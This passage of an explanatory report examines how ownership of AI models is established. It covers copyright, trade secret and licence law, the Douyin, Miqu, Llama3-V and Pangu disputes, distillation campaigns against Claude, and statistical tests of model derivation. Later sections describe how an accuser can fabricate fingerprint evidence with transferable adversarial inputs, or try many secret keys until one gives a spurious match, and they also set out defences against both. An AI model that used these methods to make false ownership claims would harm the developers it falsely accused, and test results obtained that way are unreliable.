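The law on outputs is fairly clear in the United States. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that copyright requires a human author. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) concludes that if a model's outputs have no copyright, training another model on them isn't infringement, at least under traditional doctrine. Karim adds that copyright doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation, and that a student model copies its teacher's behaviour rather than its text.

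A passage that a person wrote, however, stays protected when a model repeats it in an answer. The right belongs to the writer, so if C learned such a passage from P's answers, the writer might have a claim against C's developer even though P's owner had none.

Weights are harder to classify. People choose the architecture, training data and settings, so one can argue that the finished weights are a human creation. The counterargument is that an automatic process computes the billions of numbers and nobody chooses any of them.

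Even if copyright protects weights, it has its own definition of derivation. US law defines a derivative work as one based on earlier works, such as a translation or a film of a novel. To win an infringement case, the owner generally has to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the new work is substantially similar to its protected parts. In software cases, courts filter out the unprotected ideas and processes, then compare what remains.

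The permutation test can provide very strong evidence that a developer started from P's weights, but it doesn't measure how similar the developer's model is to P in any sense that matters to copyright. A court could accept that the developer copied P and still have to decide whether enough of P remained in the new model.

E is also unlikely to be a derivative work under copyright law, because copyright doesn't protect systems or methods, such as a published design. If E's developer wrote new code from P's technical paper, E may contain no protected material from P. US courts have accepted a similar "clean room" method for software, in which programmers build a compatible product without referring to the original's protected code.

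### The "copyright laundering" proposal

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, want a much broader rule, to protect people whose work is used as training data rather than the owners of models. They worry about chains of student models. Suppose a company trains a model on novels without permission, a second model learns from its filtered outputs, and a third learns from the second. A novelist who sues over the third model may be unable to show either that its developer had access to the novel or that any output resembles it.

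Their solution borrows from US criminal procedure. If the police find evidence through an illegal search, courts usually exclude it as "fruit of the poisonous tree". The proposed rule for AI models has four steps:

1. A court rules that the training of an original model infringed copyright.
2. The author shows some initial evidence that a later model is "principally derived" from it.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, and its developer has to prove otherwise.
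4. If the developer fails, the court chooses a remedy, such as a royalty, an order to disable one part of the model or, in exceptional cases, destruction.

A developer could defend the model by proving that it was trained independently, using records such as dataset lists, licences and checkpoint histories. The other defence is to remove the taint by retraining the model from scratch on clean data or making it unlearn the material. Mukherjee and Chang would allow technical tests of whether the taint had been removed, but only as supporting evidence, because the tests have known error rates.

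"Principally derived" covers a fine-tuned copy, a merge, a student, and any model for which another model's outputs made up a material portion of the training data. If P were the infringing original, the rule would include suspects A, B and C, and would include D only if P's answers made up a material portion of its training data. If the infringing model were instead the base that P and F share, the rule would include both. The rule would not help P's owner take action against C.

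The main argument for the rule is that the developer has the training records and the author doesn't. US patent law already shifts the burden of proof in some disputes over secret manufacturing processes for the same reason.

Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that the proposal goes beyond current copyright law. Courts normally ask whether the final product infringes, not whether an earlier step was unlawful. Their paper cites the law professor Mark Lemley, who warned in 2017 that a strict version of the rule could punish valuable products that don't infringe anything themselves. Lemley would consider the infringer's state of mind, how likely anyone was to detect the infringement, and how much the later product contributed. Mukherjee and Chang reply that these factors are too hard to assess over several generations of models.

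They also expect critics to say that the rule would discourage innovation and undermine fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Their answer on fair use is convincing, because the rule applies only after a court has found that the original training was not fair use, so courts would still apply the doctrine first. Their answer on innovation is less convincing. They argue that record-keeping will get cheaper and that developers can replace individual components, but a small developer who innocently used a public dataset might still have to prove where millions of answers came from.

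The second step is also a problem because the author needs initial evidence of derivation before the burden shifts, and Mukherjee and Chang say that detecting the original works in late generations is practically impossible. If the suspect is a modified copy, comparing weights could provide that evidence. For a student of a student, none of the tests described earlier has been shown to work reliably, so authors might still depend on leaks or on whatever a court orders the developer to disclose.

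### Trade secrets and contracts

A company that keeps P's weights private can also treat them as a trade secret, meaning valuable information that it takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. 吴 and 郑 (2026), in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* ("Trade secret protection for AI innovation"), explain why this appeals to Chinese AI companies. Patents don't easily cover a dataset or a pure algorithm, and copyright protects only the form of code or data. Trade secret protection covers more kinds of information, starts automatically and doesn't require publication. 吴 and 郑 use a case about a recommendation algorithm to illustrate how an algorithm that uses an existing model can qualify.

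Trade secret law concerns how someone got the information. Taking P's weights from a company server is improper, but working out how a product behaves by studying it is often lawful. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid legal duty limits this.

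If P is available to the public, sending it questions and studying the answers looks much more like testing a product than taking a file. So C's developer would have a reasonable defence against a trade secret claim, although a promise not to distil P could weaken that defence, especially under the EU's wording. E's developer has a stronger defence, because a design that P's owner has published is no longer secret. For the same reason, the owner of an open-weight model can't claim its published weights as a trade secret.

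A contract can forbid conduct that copyright and trade secret law both allow, but it generally binds only the parties. A customer who accepts a ban on distillation when opening an account with P's owner has to follow it. Someone who later downloads that customer's collection of P's answers hasn't agreed to the ban, though the owner might have a claim against the customer for sharing the answers.

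The same problem affects open-weight licences. A participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing* distinguishes people who download a model with its licence from people who only use a hosted version or collect published outputs. The first group has arguably accepted the terms, but the second may never have seen them.

Google's older Gemma terms partly address this. Anyone who offers Gemma as a hosted service has to include Google's use restrictions in the agreement with their own customers. This chain of agreements can continue as long as each company gives the next one access to the model. It ends once someone posts the model's outputs publicly, because outputs are not Model Derivatives and carry no conditions. D's developer could therefore train on posted outputs from an older Gemma model without having agreed to anything.

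### The Douyin ruling on structure and parameters

A court in China has protected a model without relying on copyright, a trade secret or a contract. On 15 June 2020, the company behind Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. Fifty days later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. Douyin's company sued, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters (weights) of the Douyin model.

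The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled in Douyin's favour on 31 March 2025, upholding an earlier judgment. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), Douyin's and Yiruike's models were largely identical in architecture and in the data of their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The court protected Douyin's model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law rather than under copyright.

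The court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's model, how the two models' structures and parameters compared, and whether Yiruike had developed its own model independently. The court found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's model directly. According to China IP Law Update's summary of the ruling in *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025), Yiruike had to bear the consequences because there was no evidence to the contrary.

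The court required more than copying. It also found that Douyin's company had invested heavily in its model, including in artists' drawings for the training data. Yiruike had avoided those costs, then competed for the same users with an effect that could replace Douyin's. The court's reasoning resembles Nikolić and colleagues' view that deriving a model means customising it cheaply.

The Supreme People's Court included the dispute in a list of typical cases in September 2025. It publishes such lists to make courts' decisions more consistent, so the ruling is likely to influence other Chinese judges.

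The facts of the case don't support reading it as a bar on reusing another company's architecture, even though the summary refers to "AI model structure and parameters". Yiruike's model matched Douyin's in both structure and parameters, and the court found that Yiruike had used Douyin's actual model. The court did not have to decide whether E's developer may build a published architecture and train new weights.

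The ruling doesn't settle the case of C either. A Chinese owner could argue that a student also saves its developer the cost of training and takes customers from the teacher's owner. But C's developer spent money collecting answers and training new weights, and didn't use P's parameters directly. A court would have to decide whether that difference mattered.

### Which tests can support which claims

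The table matches each legal basis with the tests that could support it. In every case, the owner also has to prove facts that no comparison of models can establish.

| Legal basis | Useful test | What the owner has to prove in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright in weights | Permutation test or another comparison of weights | Copyright protects the weights, enough of them remains, and the developer had no permission |
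| Copyright in code | Comparison of code | The owner has rights in the shared parts, and the developer broke their licence |
| Licence conditions on modified copies | Comparison of weights or, with prompts only, the agreement test by Nikolić and colleagues | The licence binds the developer, who broke one of its conditions |
| Terms on distillation | DistillDetect, SCOUT or a watermark | The developer accepted the terms, which cover this use of the answers |
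| Trade secret in weights | Comparison of weights | The weights were secret, and someone acquired or used them improperly |
| Unfair competition, as in the Douyin case | Comparison of weights and architecture | The owner invested in the model, the developer probably had access, and the copying harmed competition |

A developer can breach a licence without leaving anything for an ownership test to detect. Suppose a developer asks Llama 4 to grade web pages, then trains a new model from a new initialisation on the pages with the highest grades. The developer has used Llama 4 to improve another AI model, so on a natural reading of Meta's licence, distributing the new model under a name that doesn't begin with "Llama" would be a breach. But the new model has none of Llama 4's weights and never trained on text that Llama 4 wrote. The permutation test should be negative, and neither SCOUT nor a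 watermark test would have any inherited pattern to detect. Only the developer's records or a witness could show that Llama 4 had been used.

A test can also link two models when no licence has been broken. Suppose that P and its sibling F are both fine-tunes of Gemma 4, and that F's developer kept all the notices that Apache 2.0 requires. The permutation test would link F to P, probably with a tiny p-value, because both started from the same weights. Google would have no complaint, since its licence allows fine-tuning. P's owner would have no claim either, because F's developer never used P or made an agreement with its owner. Even A, which is a copy of P, would break no licence if P's owner had released P under Apache 2.0 and A's developer had followed the licence's terms.

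## Does a positive test show that a model was stolen?

Theft is something a person does, and an ownership test only compares models. Suppose P's owner runs the permutation test on a suspect model and gets a p-value of 10<sup>-50</sup>. To show that someone stole P, the owner still has to answer five questions:

1. Did P exist before the suspect model?
2. Does the suspect come from P itself, or do both come from a third model?
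3. How did the suspect's developer get P's weights or answers?
4. Who took them?
5. Did the owner give permission, for example through a licence?

Tests can help establish which model came first and whether one was derived from the other. They can also suggest whether the developer copied the original model's weights or trained on its answers, but they can't show whether the weights came from a public download or a break-in. Comparing models also can't identify the person responsible or show whether the owner gave permission.

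### Miqu and the injured party

A correct test result can suggest the wrong victim, as the case of the leaked model Miqu shows. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that Miqu derives from Meta's Llama 2. Meta had published Llama 2 under a licence that let other companies retrain it, and Mistral's chief executive said that Mistral had done so. Mistral was the injured party, because someone had published its retrained version without permission, but a person who had only the test result might have concluded that Meta was.

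The p-value doesn't show which model came first. Publication dates can help, but they prove only that a model existed by a certain day. An anonymous user put Miqu's weights online before Mistral had released them, so anyone going by dates alone would have mistaken the uploader for the original developer.

P's owner could make a similar mistake with F, P's sibling, because the permutation test links the two models. Only the base model's developer could have a complaint about F, and that developer may have given everyone permission to fine-tune the base model.

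An examiner who has the base model's weights can check for this by comparing what each developer changed. If *W<sub>0</sub>* stands for the base's weights, *P* for the protected model's and *S* for the suspect's, the cosine similarity of the changes is

$$c = \frac{(S - W_0)\cdot(P - W_0)}{\|S - W_0\|\,\|P - W_0\|}$$

Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so *c* should be close to 0 for F. A contains all of P's changes plus its own. If its own changes are as large as P's and unrelated to them, *c* is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If we didn't subtract the base, both A and F could score 0.99 or more against P.

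Mistral had its own copy of the retrained model, so it could have run this comparison on Miqu, and the result should have been close to 1. The method is less reliable if two developers fine-tuned the same base on similar data, since their changes may point in similar directions. A high value of *c* also doesn't show which of the two models came first.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

In the 2024 dispute over whether Llama3-V was copied from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a match between the language parts of the two models would have proved little, because both teams had openly built on Meta's Llama 3. The MiniCPM team had given its model the unusual ability to read characters on ancient Chinese bamboo slips, by training it on images that the team had labelled itself and never published. As evidence of copying, the team said that Llama3-V could read the characters too and made the same kinds of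 mistakes.

This was good evidence of which model came first and of whether one was derived from the other. Neither developer could have got the ability from Llama 3, and only the MiniCPM team had the images. The shared ability also made it hard to believe that the two models had gained it independently, whereas similar scores on a public benchmark would not have ruled out independent development so convincingly.

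The shared ability couldn't show how the Llama3-V team got the model or who decided to use it. The team had probably downloaded MiniCPM's weights, which were already publicly available online, and its admission then settled the matter. The complaint was that the team hadn't given credit for the model, not that it had broken in to get it.

### Anthropic's account records

Accusations of distillation usually start when a company notices suspicious customers, often before there is a suspect model to test. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of collecting answers from Claude models to improve their own. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

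| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

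Anthropic also matched IP addresses, which identify internet connections. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions.

These figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. The campaigns stood out only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together and found variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Resellers made the campaigns harder to detect. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, so an account with suspicious traffic could also have carried innocent requests.

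If Anthropic's description is accurate, its records are strong evidence of who collected the answers. Shared payment methods show that accounts belong together, and metadata traced to named employees connects those accounts to a company. But outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic described its records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the post to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

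The evidence that the developers trained on the answers is less direct. It is strongest for MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic detected before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that wanted to compare Claude with its own model might also switch quickly, but it would hardly need 13 million exchanges. Training is the most likely purpose, although the records don't show which answers MiniMax kept or which of its models it trained on them.

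Some of the requests might leave no trace that a model test could find. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way doesn't imitate Claude's text, so DistillDetect and SCOUT could miss it even if Claude's grades had improved the model considerably.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven developers based in China. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the seven included Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

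The September report also shows that the person who collects answers may not be the one who trains on them. Some developers bought transcripts from resellers, who often save their customers' conversations with Claude without telling them. Such a developer may never have opened an account, so the account records would lead to the reseller or its customers.

Other developers secretly forwarded their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. An examiner who only sends prompts to one of these developers' services may be testing Claude instead of the suspect model, as can also happen with watermark tests.

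### The accusation over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. In April, he had more broadly accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported.

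Kratsios said that Moonshot ran an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. He also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train K3.

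Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). But Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. China also rejected the accusation and said that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

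Xian's argument is a good one against the idea that Moonshot built K3 on Fable's answers from the start, because pre-training a model of that size takes much longer than two weeks. But fine-tuning comes later and can be short. Rawat and colleagues trained each of their student models on only about 1,000 answers. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers in the last days before the launch. The dates also don't rule out training on answers from earlier Claude models, of which Moonshot had already collected millions, by Anthropic's count.

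Several AI researchers called the US accusation against Moonshot "political" or "reckless", according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. They objected that the government had given no justification for its claim, which is a reason to doubt that the distillation happened. They also argued that nobody owns copyright in a model's outputs, so training on them isn't theft of intellectual property. This legal objection would stand even if Moonshot admitted to the distillation, although the company could still have broken Anthropic's terms of service.

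Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a statement in which Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" to open innovation and condemned only the large-scale, covert kind. Anthropic similarly defines illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation. A test on K3 couldn't distinguish legitimate from illicit distillation, because nothing in a model shows whether the distillation was covert or authorised.

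On 8 September, three US agencies, the FBI, CISA and the NSA, published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It lists the US models that each of six companies targeted and describes how they disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege that Moonshot used 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and K3, CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported. The agencies say China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

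The agencies' allegation is more specific than Kratsios's post, and it covers both collection and training. But the two need different evidence. A list of the models that a company queried, however detailed, supports only the first. To show that the answers went into K3, the agencies would need something else, such as Moonshot's training files, a witness or a test on K3 itself. The agencies also accepted that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", in a passage quoted by Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*

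By late November, companies' efforts to block distillation were affecting Chinese developers, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source said better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5, the next large model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). If so, Z.AI was relying on answers from other companies' models, since blocking them would otherwise have made no difference. The delay isn't evidence about K3. The sources expected the possible loss of overseas computing power, rather than the safeguards, to slow Moonshot's next releases. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, the subject of the other half of Kratsios's accusation.

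Because K3's weights are public, outside researchers could look for signs of a teacher, but a positive result would be hard to interpret. If Moonshot did train on 18 models, their styles would be mixed together, and several of the candidate teachers would be related versions of Claude. A match with Claude could come from answers that Moonshot collected long before Fable was available, or from Claude's answers in public datasets, as with suspect D. To support Kratsios's claim, a test would have to distinguish Fable from the earlier Claude models.

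### Combining records with a model test

Account records and model tests answer different questions about suspect C, the student trained on P's answers.

| Question | Account records | Test on the suspect model |
|---|---|---|
| Did certain accounts collect P's answers? | Yes | No |
| Who controlled the accounts? | Sometimes, from payments and metadata | No |
| Had the account holder accepted a ban on distillation? | Usually | No |
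| Did the suspect model learn from P's answers? | Only indirectly | Often, but with errors |
| Did it learn from the answers sent to those accounts? | No | Only if the owner tests those answers separately |

Suppose the records connect the accounts to C's developer, and SCOUT picks P as C's teacher. Together, these findings make a strong circumstantial case that the developer trained C on P's answers in breach of the terms. Either finding alone would be weaker evidence, because a developer can collect answers without using them, and a model can resemble P because of public data. Even with both, there could be an innocent explanation, since the developer might have collected P's answers only to evaluate P, then trained C on a public dataset that also contained some of P's answers.

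P's owner could rule this out with an experiment. For each recorded prompt from the suspicious accounts, the owner has the same version of P write a second answer with the same settings. This second answer never leaves the company. The owner then checks whether C assigns the higher probability to the second answer or to the one the accounts received.

If C never learned from the answers that P sent, there is nothing to distinguish a sent answer from an unsent one, since P produced both in the same way. C should prefer the sent answer about half the time. With *n* prompts, of which C prefers the sent answer on *k*, the test statistic is

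$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

If C prefers the sent answer on 560 of 1,000 prompts, *z* is about 3.8. A result at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. A model that had only picked up P's style, or had learned from other answers by P, should prefer the sent answer only about half the time. The experiment therefore separates C from most models like D, which resemblance alone can't do.

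The test works only if the owner kept the prompts and answers, can still run the old version of P, and can obtain C's probabilities, which is easiest if C's weights are public. A negative result wouldn't rule out that C's developer used the answers, since they may have used only a few.

Even a clear positive result shows only that the answers sent to those accounts reached C's training data. If the accounts belonged to a reseller that sold its transcripts, C's developer may have bought them without knowing how the reseller got them. Payment records or messages between the two companies could show what the developer knew.

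## How does the chosen scope change the risk of a false claim?

An ownership claim is false if the model lies outside the scope the owner is claiming, whether the accuser makes the claim by mistake or in bad faith. The same test results can therefore look very accurate or very inaccurate, depending on the scope.

### One set of results, two error rates

Suppose an examiner tests 1,000 suspect models against P, with these invented results.

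| Suspects | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified copies of P | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| Output-trained models that learned from P's answers | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Unrelated models | 750 | 7 | 743 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

If only copies count as derived, 48 of the test's 135 flags (36%) are correct, and it detects 96% of the copies. If models trained on another model's outputs also count, 128 of the flags (95%) are correct, but the test detects only 51% of the derived models.

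The scope also changes what a negative result means. Of the 865 models the test didn't flag, 2 (0.2%) counted as derived under the narrow scope and 122 (14%) under the broad scope. A developer whose model isn't flagged therefore has good evidence against an accusation of copying weights, but weaker evidence against an accusation of distillation.

All these figures are accurate, but using a figure from one scope to support a claim under another can lead to false accusations. The test's developer could use the broad scope and advertise that 95% of flags are correct. If P's owner then treated each flag as proof of copied weights, 64% of the accusations would be false. Most of the 87 wrongly accused developers would have used P's answers in some way, perhaps by accident, but seven would have had nothing to do with P.

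The percentages also depend on which models the examiner tests. If the examiner tests 10 copies, 40 output-trained models and 950 unrelated ones, the same detection rates would make 28% of flags correct under the narrow scope and 74% under the broad one. An owner who scans a whole public repository should therefore expect a larger share of false flags than one who tests only models already suspected on other evidence.

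### How honest accusers go wrong

An honest accuser can make a false claim when an independent model was trained on data similar to the owner's. For example, the dataset inference test by Maini and colleagues can flag a model trained on different examples of the same kind. Liu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. On a normalised scale, the highest-scoring independent model got 90 and the lowest-scoring copy got 73, so no threshold could separate the two groups.

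Other tests are less sensitive to shared data. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) trained four small language models, one for each pairing of two initialisations with two datasets. Their weight-based test linked the models that shared an initialisation, but found no significant link between models that shared only their data. They also ran REEF, an older method that compares two models' internal activations. It found similarities above 0.9 in some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, although the two models have no known link.

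A shared teacher can mislead an examiner too. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes a fingerprint based on a model's outputs. For each of five students of DeepSeek's R1, the researchers ranked 33 other models by similarity. The open-weight base that the student started from came first for only one student and second for the other four. For one 14-billion-weight student, the closest match was another student of R1, built on a different base. An accuser who assumed that the top match was the parent would have named a model that shared only a teacher and a family of base models with the suspect.

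In the same experiment, the closest match for two of the students was a sibling, the chat version of the student's base model. If the examiner had listed that sibling but not the base, the sibling would have looked like the parent. The closest match for the smallest student was Qwen3-0.6B, which Alibaba released months after DeepSeek released the student.

After heavy retraining, a test can identify the wrong company as the source of a model's weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares models by the probabilities of their one-token answers. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Llama 3.3, but the model's answer probabilities were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. A claim based on this similarity that Nvidia started from Qwen's weights would be false.

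The same method found a much closer match for Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model without naming a base. Its distance from Qwen3 235B was 0.141, while two samples from a single model typically differ by 0.140. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that each model was the other's nearest neighbour. This is strong evidence that they answer alike, but *Forty Questions* concludes that the match doesn't prove derivation. It doesn't show whether Writer reused Qwen's weights, trained on its answers or did something else. Writer's service also bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so hidden instructions may be affecting the answers.

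Less exact matches call for more caution. The test in *One Token Is Enough* accepts 7.3% of false identity claims at the threshold where its false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. The comparison covered 165 models, so at that threshold an average model would match about 12 of the other 164 by mistake.

Examiners can also set a threshold using the wrong comparison models. Rawat and colleagues fitted a threshold to their own student models, where it was right in 85.5% of cases, but on public models it was right in only 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The strength of the signal depends heavily on the teacher. Students of Llama 3.3 70B show only a faint signal, so including them lowers the threshold, and a model can then exceed it through ordinary resemblance to a reasoning model. Four of the five false detections described earlier occurred when the researchers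 set the threshold without any students of GPT-OSS-120B. When they instead used six public students of R1 to set the threshold for a seventh, accuracy rose to 92.9%, with no false detections.

### The Pangu dispute

Several of these problems arose in a public accusation against Huawei. On 30 June 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI claimed, in an analysis posted on GitHub, that Huawei had built Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer turns an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continues training it.

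The analysis, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measures how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices. There are four kinds of matrix (for queries, keys, values and outputs), so each model has four sequences of numbers, with one number per layer. For each kind *M*, the score is the correlation between the two models' sequences:

$$\rho^M = \mathrm{corr}(S_A^M, S_B^M)$$

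Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had four scores as a pair: 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Documented derivatives, including an upcycled Qwen model, closely resembled their parents.

Two models can have a high correlation without sharing any weights. The sequences (1, 2, 3, 4) and (10, 11, 13, 14) have a correlation of 0.99 because both rise. The LayerNorm comparison in the Solar dispute failed for a similar reason, and unrelated models scored just as high in it. In the comparison of Pangu and Qwen, most other pairs scored much lower than 0.927, which suggests that these two models have something unusual in common.

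The background range doesn't establish the false positive rate. Pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9, although Alibaba trained many of those models separately, so similar data and training methods may be enough to produce a high score. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, which aren't independent because each model appears in eleven of them. That is too little evidence to estimate a small false positive rate.

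The measure has had mixed results in later studies. Zhang and Goldstein report that it classified 99.6% of cases correctly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of base models and their derivatives. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that models with a shared base scored high, but scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from one series. The measure is therefore good at finding reused weights, but a high score alone doesn't rule out other kinds of similarity.

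Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July. Its Noah's Ark Lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips and that the open-source code in the model was properly licensed and marked, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The accusers' analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

The other evidence concerns different relationships. zhangxinyue (2025) reported that Huawei's code contained a copyright notice from the Qwen team. That suggests Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, but not that it reused the weights. Huawei's statement about open-source components would allow for reused code. A former employee also claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a news summary in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). A witness to the training could be very valuable, but "elements" might mean code, data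 or weights.

Yoon and colleagues claimed much more than their measurements showed. They wrote of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and said that the main contributors were probably aware of their misconduct, but comparing weights cannot show what Huawei's staff knew. They also said that such similar patterns were extremely unlikely to arise independently, but they did not calculate the probability.

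Whether Huawei started from Qwen's weights remains unresolved. Training logs and early checkpoints, like those Upstage showed for Solar, would be the best evidence in Huawei's favour. Because Pangu's weights are public, outsiders can also test for traces of a shared initialisation. Zhang and Goldstein's test compares the numbers that two models store for the tokens they have in common, so it can work even if the models use different tokenizers, as Pangu and Qwen do. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu among "models of unclear origin" and say their method isn't designed to make direct accusations.

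### Evidence prepared in advance

Many ownership tests check whether the suspect model gives the same unusual answers as the protected model to inputs that the owner chose. These tests rely on the owner choosing the inputs honestly, so a dishonest accuser can create a false match deliberately.

Researchers had long known that an image altered to fool one classifier often fools others. Liu and colleagues showed that an accuser can use this to prepare inputs that mislead most models trained for the same task. An innocent model will then match the evidence, even if the accuser never had access to it. A trusted timestamp doesn't prevent this, because the accuser can prepare the evidence before the innocent model is trained.

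Liu and colleagues tried the attack on six of the 16 schemes they surveyed. The table shows the three thresholds a judge could use, measured on CIFAR-10, and the score of an innocent model whose design and training images both differed from the accuser's. The first four schemes are watermarks and the last two are fingerprints.

| Scheme | Highest independent score | Average | Lowest extracted score | Innocent model under attack |
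|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li (b) | 23.0 | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 1.0 | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Lukas | 28.0 | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference | 90.0 | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

The false claim succeeded against all six schemes when the threshold was the average, but failed against Li (b) and DAWN when it was the lowest extracted score. For most schemes, however, using the lowest score also makes it easier for a real thief to escape, because a small change to a stolen model may push its score below the threshold.

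The attack also worked on Amazon's commercial image-recognition service, Rekognition. Liu and colleagues got a score of 0 when they ran dataset inference honestly, using a public collection of celebrity photographs, and 99.9 when they used manipulated evidence.

They proposed four kinds of defence:

- The judge trains several independent models and rejects any evidence that flags them too. An accuser who can query those models might learn to get around the check, so the judge would have to limit the number of claims.
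- The judge chooses the inputs. For most fingerprints this can wait until a dispute begins, but for watermarks the judge has to take part before every release.
- Developers train their models to resist misleading inputs. In one experiment this cut the match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Such training takes 3 to 30 times as long.
- For DAWN, which marks some of the answers sent to customers, customers sign their queries so that the owner can't alter them afterwards. The owner could still collude with a customer.

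These results are from 2023 and concern image models, so the success rates don't apply to current tests for language models. Some later tests give the accuser less freedom. The permutation test uses no prompts, and Nikolić and colleagues use random ones. *Stemma* drops questions that an unrelated background model gets wrong in the same way, which resembles the first defence. But in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting*, the owner chooses a private list of prompts and target answers. Its accuracy figures apply only when the owner is honest, so a judge would need to try the prompts on independent models before relying on them.

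If a test uses a secret key and the owner can choose it after seeing the suspect model, the owner can try many keys and report only one that appears to show derivation. Suppose the test gives an unrelated model a p-value of 0.001 or less one time in 1,000. An owner who secretly tries 1,000 keys then has a 63% chance of finding at least one that gives such a p-value. The owner can rule this out by registering a single key before the suspect model exists.

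### Zero errors in 107 pairs

Owners and judges may be tempted to trust a test that has never made a false accusation. The *modelDNA* tool wrongly flagged none of 107 unrelated pairs. If the pairs were independent and each had the same chance *p* of a false positive, the 95% upper bound on *p* would come from

$$(1-p)^{107} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.028$$

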